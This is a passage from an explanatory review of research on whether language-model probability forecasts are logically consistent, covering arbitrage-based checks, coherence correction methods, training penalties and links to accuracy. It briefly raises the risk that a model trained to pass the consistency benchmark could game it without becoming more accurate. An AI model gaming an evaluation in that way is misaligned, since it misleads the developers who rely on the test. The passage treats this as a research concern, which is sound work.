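Paleka and colleagues collected questions from three sources. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all due to resolve between May and August 2024. They used news articles from July and August 2024 to generate another 2,621, and measured accuracy on 1,000 of these. GPT-4o generated the third set, which is about events up to 2028.

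The answer to a question based on a news article is usually yes, because newspapers mostly report what happened. To reduce this bias, GPT-4o changed one or two details of each question. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. A language model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%.

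GPT-4o also wrote the linked questions. The negation check needs only one original question, but the "and" check needs two, and most random pairs make strange combinations, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check.

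A final step rejected groups of questions that didn't have the intended logical relation. Left in, they would make a consistent forecaster look inconsistent. The verifying model's instructions include an example of a pair to reject. The first question is whether at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world's population is at least 6 billion.

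### Failure rates

The table gives the share of question groups with an arbitrage profit of at least 0.01. The first two columns are for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The last column is for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, on the questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
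| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

The "consequence" and "and" checks have some of the lowest failure rates partly because they allow a range of answers. Even a forecaster who picked numbers at random would satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) half the time. The negation check requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, within the small tolerance.

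Random variation between runs causes some of the failures. Fluri and colleagues asked their models the same question four times and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations in their paraphrase test.

The 2028 benchmark contains 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and 300 linked groups for each check. Developers can use it to compare forecasters on long-range questions before anyone can measure the forecasters' accuracy. A developer could train a model to pass this particular test, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any similar benchmark secret.

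### Which checks track accuracy

Passing the checks would be more useful if it indicated accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared average violations with Brier scores for eight language models, most of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate.

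| Check | Arbitrage: sites | Arbitrage: news | Frequentist: sites | Frequentist: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
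| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites. The negation check had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, where more accurate forecasters tended to contradict themselves slightly more.

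These numbers are imprecise because there were only 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions. The standard 95% interval for the 0.92 is about 0.76 to 0.97, and for the −0.36 it is about −0.77 to 0.27. The true uncertainty is larger, since several of the forecasters are the same model with a different prompt. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it is probably somewhat too high. But the conditional check did well in all four columns, so its success is probably not due to chance.

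The differences may be partly because some checks are easier for a cautious model to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks and fails only "but" and the two conditional checks. On the news questions, those three and the "and" check had the strongest correlations with accuracy. A model can reduce its negation errors by staying close to 50%, but the conditional check penalizes this, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

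The correlations could also arise because better models are better at everything, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.85 and 0.49 to 0.66 respectively. This suggests that consistency predicts forecasting performance better than exam results do, but a dozen forecasters are too few to separate consistency from general ability.

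The accuracy scores also have problems. A weaker model with more recent training data can outscore a stronger one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) warns that information from after the forecast date leaks into such tests in many ways, which makes their results hard to trust. These problems are one reason to want checks that don't need outcomes, but the same problems make it harder to show that the checks predict accuracy.

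### ArbitrageForecaster

A more direct test is to make one model more consistent and see whether its forecasts improve. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which answers a question in four steps:

1. Write the related questions for one of the checks.
2. Ask the base model for a probability on each question, including the original.
3. Calculate the prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against these answers.
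4. Return the new price for the original question and discard the rest.

If the base model gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to not-A, the system answers 0.45 for A.

Correcting each question separately in this way doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Suppose the base model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. For the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and answers about 0.65. The two answers are still ten points apart because each came from a different pair of questions.

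The system can reduce this gap by applying the same correction to its own answers. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers converge to values strictly between 0 and 1 as the number of rounds grows, violations of that check approach zero. But using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or almost 5.8 million, for four. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. The researchers therefore tested only a few checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model.

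The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds. The first six rows give average arbitrage profits, and lower numbers are better in every row.

| | Base model | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
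| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for both negation and paraphrase nearly eliminated both kinds of violation, but the Brier score still worsened, rising to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks.

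Confusingly worded negations may explain the damage. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.2 and not-A 0.8, which is consistent. It gives "A and B" 0.1, but wrongly answers 0.5 to the awkward question of whether A and B will *not* both happen. The correction leaves A at 0.2 and raises "A and B" to 0.25, so "A and B" becomes more likely than A, which it wasn't in the base model's answers.

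The expected-evidence correction did better than the overall conclusion suggests, lowering the average violation on all ten checks and improving the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues had predicted an improvement because this check brings in information from other questions, but they consider the evidence unclear. After four rounds, each corrected forecast draws on 13 answers from the base model, so part of the gain may come simply from averaging.

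### Why the theorem on coherent forecasts doesn't help here

Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees a lower total penalty for a whole corrected set of forecasts. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each set, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

The arbitrage profit is a guarantee of this kind, because it equals the smallest amount by which the corrected answers can reduce the total logarithmic penalty. The table shows the penalties for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 if A happens.

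| | Penalty on A | Penalty on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers: 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 1.609 |
| Corrected answers: 0.449 and 0.551 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.599 |

The total falls by 0.01, as guaranteed, but the forecast for A gets worse. ArbitrageForecaster returns the forecast for A and discards the one that improved. The experiment scored the original questions by the Brier score, while the guarantee covers the logarithmic penalty on all the questions in a group.

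*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* uses an election example to show that correcting an inconsistency can make an individual forecast worse. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast less accurate, because 40% was exactly right.

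### Optimizing for the check

Developers could also train a model to pass the checks, but then passing might no longer indicate accuracy. Fluri and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question before answering both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, a difference of only five groups out of 51.

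Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks at once would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. To keep models from learning the test, they suggest that an adversary could search for questions a model is likely to fail. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) does something similar with the conditional check, chosen for its correlation with accuracy. It asks the model for five forecasts on each question and picks the ten examples with the worst violations. A second model then writes new questions on related topics, eventually producing about 60 difficult ones.

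*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing Dutch books during training, but only as a supplement to other training signals, because a coherent model can still hold absurd beliefs.

### Newer models

Newer models do well on some simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether forecasts are consistent across mutually exclusive outcomes and across chains in which one outcome implies the next. Most models had excellent scores on both. These checks compare outcomes within a single event, so they are probably easier to pass than checks that link separate questions.

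Training on outcomes can also improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news. They rewarded it for accurate answers and well-judged probabilities, not for consistency, but its long-range forecasts became much more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks. This fits the view that models become more consistent as they get better at forecasting, though it doesn't show that consistency improves forecasts.

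*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested the reverse direction on GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, another model wrote a group of related ones, about six on average. GPT-5.1's forecasts were still often inconsistent. Its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The study then compared several ways to improve the forecasts. The Brier scores cover only the original questions.

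| Method | Brier score | Squared error on negations |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.1517 | 0.0468 |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | 0.1474 | 0 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1417 | 0.0112 |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | 0.1577 | 0 |
| Trained reconciler | 0.1375 | 0.0052 |
| Trained reconciler, no consistency penalty | 0.1370 | 0.0223 |
| Trained reconciler, no access to the reasoning | 0.1476 | 0.0070 |

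Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improved the Brier score by 2.8%, less than half as much as averaging ten runs. Averaging removed 76% of the squared error on negations, so much of that error was random. It removed only 21% of the error on larger sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, which suggests a more systematic bias. Given all the numbers and the rules they had to satisfy, GPT-5.1 produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were 4% less accurate.

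The trained reconciler is a smaller model that reads GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of questions together with the reasoning behind them. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, penalized contradictions and discouraged large changes to the original forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the forecasts less consistent but did not significantly change their accuracy. Removing the reasoning cut the improvement to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent ones.

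## Stock-return forecasts tested for guaranteed betting losses

While the ten checks cover two to four questions at a time, Andrews and Sarkar test a whole set of forecasts at once. They had language models forecast stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against all the answers together.

### The linear program

The main events concern one stock's return on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar divide the return by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns and call the result z. They sort z into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. z will fall in exactly one bin, so the bins are the possible worlds. An event is a group of bins, such as "z is between −1 and 1". Four bins form 16 groups, and leaving out the empty group and the group of all four gives 14 events.

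Let p(i) be the model's probability for event i, and let M(i,j) be 1 if event i is true in world j and 0 if it isn't. The bettor chooses a stake b(i) on each event. A positive stake buys that many $1 tickets at the price p(i), and a negative stake sells them. In world j, the bettor's profit is the sum over all events of

b(i) × (M(i,j) − p(i)).

The program chooses the stakes that maximize the bettor's profit in the world where that profit is lowest. The absolute values of the stakes can add up to at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could double any profit by doubling every stake. To make the problem linear, the program maximizes a variable t, the guaranteed profit, subject to the profit in every world being at least t. The maximum guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

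Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with an unusually incoherent set of answers, in which the bettor uses only three of the events:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| z is from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy ⅓ |
| z is from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy ⅓ |
| z is from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell ⅓ |

The two halves add up to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the whole. The bettor pays $0.2611 for the halves and receives $0.2722 for the whole, gaining $0.0111. If z lands between −1 and 1, one of the halves pays ⅓ of a dollar, which covers what the bettor owes on the whole. Otherwise nobody owes anything, so the bettor keeps the $0.0111 in both cases.

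### The same number as a distance

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. It equals the smallest d for which some coherent forecast is within d of every stated probability. In the example, raising the probability of each half by 0.0111 and lowering that of the whole by 0.0111 makes the halves add up to the whole, at about 0.806. The largest change can't be any smaller, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334.

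This second reading is the *dual* of the linear program. A bettor who is sure of a profit in every world also has at least that expected profit under every probability distribution over the worlds. By the minimax theorem, the bettor's best guaranteed profit is the same if an opponent picks the distribution first and the bettor then responds. A bettor who knows the distribution stakes the whole unit on the event whose price is most wrong, and expects to gain the size of that error. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest error as small as possible.

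The distance is better for measuring incoherence than for repairing it, because it counts only the largest change, so many coherent forecasts can be equally near. The theorem guaranteeing that a repair lowers the Brier score, whatever the outcome, applies instead to the coherent forecast nearest by squared distance, which is unique.

### Results for fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The prompt gave the previous 60 returns but not the company's name. Each of the 14 questions went to the model in a separate session, as if different users had asked them. Most of the detailed tests used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released ten days before the first possible date, so its training data can't include the outcomes.

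GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. Betting against its forecasts gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too little to explain these results. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average guaranteed profit of 0.199 against it. Making its forecasts coherent would typically require changing at least one of the 14 answers by about 20 percentage points.

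Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who ignored the data and always gave that distribution's probabilities would expect a score of about 0.205, so there was little room to do better. Incoherence has no such limit and separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and 32 in Brier score.

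The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this similarity is arithmetic, because a model whose answers are 20 points from coherence could lower its Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, by moving to the nearest coherent forecast. Some of the other models also had training data from after the test dates, which could have improved their accuracy.

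### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or two days. For two stocks, Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock's 14 events and about the 16 combinations of the two stocks' bins. Adding the combinations raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Adding events can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so some increase is unsurprising.

They therefore ran a second test in which every set had four single-stock events and four combinations. In the linked sets, the four combinations covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other sets, the combinations belonged to different events, so their probabilities had no required sum. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days.

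Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the user requesting the forecast, and most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The worst were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

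An anchor of 70% could cause contradictions because the same note accompanies the questions about an event and its negation. Suppose a model would have answered 30% and 70% without the note, and the note moves every answer a quarter of the way toward 70%. The first answer rises to 40% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 110%.

A table of how often past returns had fallen in each bin made the forecasts more coherent, but a recent headline about the company made them much less coherent. Instructions to count the past returns in each bin and then adjust the counts using judgment also made the forecasts much less coherent, possibly because the model adjusts differently in each session.

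### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several runs can't make incoherence worse than it was in the average run. To see why, take the coherent forecast nearest to each run and average those. The result is coherent, because the coherent set is convex, and its distance from the averaged answers is at most the average of the runs' distances. The gain depends on whether the runs err in the same direction, as in this example with an event and its negation:

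| | Opposite errors | Profit | Same error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Run 2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 |

Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs of GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five. Its incoherence is mostly systematic, meaning that the model gives the same contradictory answers every time and more sampling won't change them. A majority vote or a median over the same runs would also mostly repeat those answers.

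GPT-5.1's errors on negations, by contrast, were mostly random, so averaging ten runs helped much more. An operator can check whether a model's errors are mostly random by rerunning a few questions before paying for a large ensemble.

A model can also give stable answers to a repeated prompt but change them when the wording changes. GPT-OSS-120B's reaction to irrelevant remarks suggests that it does this. Averaging over different wordings could then cancel errors that averaging over repeated runs of one prompt would not, unless all the wordings shift the answers in the same direction.

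### Persistent contradictions in seven models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured these two parts separately. The test uses the rule behind the expected-evidence check, known as the *law of total probability*, but with explanations that the model has to infer from evidence. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct answers are:

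- The newspaper is careful: 0.258
- The plant will close if the newspaper is careful: 0.114
- The plant will close if the newspaper is careless: 0.374
- The plant will close: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model answers each question in a separate session. Potash then compares the model's direct answer to the last question with the probability implied by its other answers, and measures the gap in log-odds. If the other answers imply 0.307 and the direct answer is 0.40, the gap is 0.41.

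For 83 of these comparisons, Potash asked every question in three wordings. A gap that varies around zero as the wording changes indicates an unstable model without a persistent contradiction, while a gap that stays on one side of zero indicates a persistent one. To estimate the persistent part, Potash squared each item's average gap, took the mean over all items, subtracted a third of the variance between wordings and took the square root. The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy gaps is rarely exactly zero, even without a persistent contradiction.

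| Model | Average gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

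The last two columns are root mean squares, which give large gaps more weight, so they can exceed the average gap.

Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent in the first column, but averaging should help GLM more. If the noise is independent from one wording to the next, averaging ten wordings would reduce GLM's typical gap from 0.54 to 0.20, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.32. The two models' intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain.

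A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent part either, because that part mostly differs from item to item. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent, whether across models (DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400) or when different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer.

In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But an operator can still use the gap to flag unreliable answers without knowing the outcomes.

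The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. Where Gemini's gaps were large, its direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for the figures implied by its other answers. Haiku's direct answers were more accurate than its implied ones, with errors of 0.89 and 1.41. Replacing the direct answers with the implied ones would therefore have reduced Gemini's average error on these items and increased Haiku's.

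### Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities

When Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 texts with three possible labels, they also measured how far the sum of the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" was from 1.

| | Average size of the gap | Average gap with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | 0.122 | +0.054 |
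| Qwen3.8-27B, first-word probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 |

Jev's errors are mostly systematic. Its answers vary slightly between identical requests, but this variation alone would produce a gap of only about 0.013, and averaging two requests reduced the gap only from 0.064 to 0.063. The main cause is that Jev gives too much probability to statements that name a single label. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so the probabilities of these statements should average 0.333, but Jev's averaged 0.380. Its probabilities for the three labels therefore added up to 1.14 on average.

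Qwen's first-word probabilities for the three labels had the opposite fault, adding up to 0.71. Averaging the two systems would give a mean total of about 0.93, closer to 1 than either system's own total. But on negations the same average would have a signed gap of −0.105, so its typical gap would be at least 0.105, compared with 0.064 for Jev alone. By convexity, a mixture is at least as coherent as its members are on average, but it can be less coherent than the best one.

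Jev also accepts multiple-choice questions, and its probabilities for the options always add up to 1. They differ from its yes/no answers for the same labels by 0.09 on average, so combining the two formats can introduce new contradictions.

### Asking all the questions together

Andrews and Sarkar reduced incoherence much more by putting all 14 events in one prompt than by averaging. With that prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped. But asking together about two events with a weaker logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone, so the benefit seems to come from the relation being visible in the prompt rather than from answering more questions at once.

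In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and other news. They gave three models 30 groups of related questions. The groups tested whether a model gave the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether its probabilities for exclusive outcomes added up to 1, and whether it rated a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one. Across separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't carry the same beliefs from one chat to the next.

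Joint questioning doesn't work for every system. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, and its negation gap stayed at 0.064. Jev's design isn't public, but it may answer each question without using its answers to the others.

Telling models about the constraint may also not be enough if they still answer separately. In one example from Kotawala (2026), four mutually exclusive outcomes received probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which total 2.5. Kotawala tried adding retrieved information, telling the models about the full set of outcomes, and having another model combine the answers. Each approach either failed or made things worse.

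Joint questioning sometimes works, but an operator can't use it when the questions arrive from different users or at different times. It also makes the answers depend on each other, so an early mistake can spread to later answers.

### Penalizing incoherence in training

Developers could instead train a model to give coherent answers even when it sees only one question. Andrews proposes using the linear program's guaranteed profit as a training penalty. A developer would generate events whose logical relations are known, ask the model for a probability for each, calculate the profit and adjust the model to reduce it. The developer should word each question in several ways so that the penalty also covers contradictions between paraphrases.

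The bettor's stakes show which answers the penalty would change. In the stock example, raising the probability of either half by 0.01 reduces the profit by 0.0033, as does lowering the probability of the whole by 0.01. The other 11 answers have a stake of zero, so the penalty would not change them. The penalty is fast to calculate if the events allow only a modest number of possible worlds.

Andrews ran no training experiments but cites several by others as evidence that training can improve coherence. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on news outcomes had 15% lower arbitrage violations across the ten checks, with a 75% drop on the "and" check but an increase on negation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) penalizes a different fault, in which a model's forecasts drift as it reads its own earlier answers, which contain no new evidence.

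In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested a betting penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. The training combined a reward for correct answers, a penalty for the profit a bettor could guarantee, and a Brier penalty that tied the probabilities to known facts. The bettor exploited contradictions between a statement and its negation, or between answers to the same question asked in Russian and in English. The table shows the guaranteed profits on new questions.

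| Training | Negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With Brier and betting penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The betting penalty almost eliminated contradictions on negation and reduced contradictions between formats by about two thirds. The Brier penalty contributed to the reduction on negation but not to the one between formats. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both penalties and 83.2% with neither, so coherence did not measurably reduce accuracy.

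In an earlier experiment without the Brier penalty, two of four training runs collapsed. Some collapsed models answered about 50% to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both patterns satisfy the bettor's test, which is why the Brier penalty matters. Even with the penalty, two of ten runs missed the stability target, one of them narrowly, and a larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in one of four runs. Changing the settings prevented collapse in four further runs.

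Dragonevskiy also used the linear program to repair the untrained model's answers. This raised accuracy on pairs of a statement and its negation from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on questions asked in two formats. The effect of training carried over, though not perfectly, to a negation phrase absent from the training data. For a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the median profit on the new phrase was 0.126 without the penalties and 0.005 with them. On the familiar phrase, it was almost zero with the penalties.

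Models that answer questions about images have a similar fault. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, describe a model that gave a probability of 0.98 to a guitar being at the upper left of a dog, but only 0.31 to a single option that merged "upper left" and "bottom right". They train models on each question with its options merged, split or reordered, and set the target for a merged option to the sum of the targets for its parts.

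In the smallest model they tested, this reduced the average inconsistency between the original and regrouped answers from 14.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Training on correct labels alone raised it to 19.3 points, much as training on correct answers alone had made Dragonevskiy's model less coherent. Both methods improved accuracy by about the same amount, from 60.8% to 67.1% with regrouped questions and to 66.6% with labels alone.

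## FutureSearch's repair of forecasts that are implausible together

A set of forecasts can pass every test of coherence and still be hard to believe. Suppose a model gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%, so no bettor could make a Dutch book against these numbers. But they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, the chance that it invades Austria is

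0.07/0.08 = 87.5%.

That leaves only one percentage point for all invasions that don't include Austria, even though Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, unlike Austria, border Russia.

The example comes from *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 study by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. FutureSearch suggests raising the first number a little and lowering the second a lot. If the new numbers are 9% and 0.2%, the implied chance for Austria falls to about 2%. The table shows the total squared error of the two forecasts.

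| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades none of these countries | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Russia invades at least one, but not Austria | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Russia invades Austria | 1.711 | 1.824 |

The original forecasts were already coherent, so Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the repair improves them, and the total score gets worse if Russia invades Austria. The repair makes sense only because Austria is an unlikely target, a judgment that requires knowledge of Europe beyond the rules of probability.

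Forecasters have long tried to write down such facts. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to the cross-impact matrices that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer built in 1966 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each cell holds an estimate of how one event would change the probability of another. Experts filled in the cells by hand, which takes 1,560 entries for 40 events. FutureSearch has a language model find the connections instead.

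### One view for each theme

FutureSearch tested nine forecasting agents on the same 1,430 yes/no questions from BTF-3, its benchmark of questions whose outcomes are already known. Each agent is a language model that searches a frozen copy of the web, reads dozens of pages and outputs a probability. One forecast takes several minutes and costs about a dollar.

A reviewing model then looks for themes that run through an agent's forecasts. For example, forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and of the date it goes public may depend on the same assumptions. FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* explains that each theme has a single "house view", and the reviewer revises the forecasts that don't fit it. The reviewer works in order of forecast date, so questions from later dates can't influence earlier forecasts.

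FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency by how many probability points the reviewer moves its forecasts, on average per question. In the Austria example, the repair moves one forecast by 1 point and the other by 6.8, an average of 3.9. The averages in the study are lower because most questions are unrelated to any other, and the reviewer doesn't change the forecasts for those.

The reviewer also made clerical errors. In eight revisions, it recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning. Usually it recorded only the first digit, so a conclusion of 45%, for example, would be recorded as 4%. FutureSearch corrected these errors before calculating the results.

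### Points moved and accuracy

The reviewer moved the forecasts of Claude Opus 5, the most accurate agent, by 0.96 points per question, and those of Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate, by 2.04. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between points moved and Brier score was 0.85, so agents that needed less repair were generally more accurate.

Nine agents are too few to estimate this correlation precisely. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.97, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the agents are the same model in different configurations. The two agents at the extremes also account for much of the correlation. Without them, the rank correlation is about 0.68 if no agents tied, and a value that high could easily arise by chance with only seven agents.

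FutureSearch compares points moved with Brier scores by counting how many of the 36 pairs of agents each measure can separate with statistical significance. Points moved separated 26 pairs and Brier scores separated 22. FutureSearch considers an exact ranking the wrong test because Brier scores can't establish one either. The four agents ranked behind Claude Opus 5 have Brier scores within 0.004 of each other.

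Points moved has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on how events turn out. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and this variation can hide small differences in skill. But a measure can separate many pairs of agents without measuring accuracy. For example, the average length of the agents' explanations might separate all 36 pairs. The count of 26 may also be too high if the test treated questions as independent, since one house view can move many forecasts at once.

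### Accuracy after the repair

The repair improved the Brier scores of all nine agents.

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | p < 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's agent software | 0.0017 | p < 0.05 |
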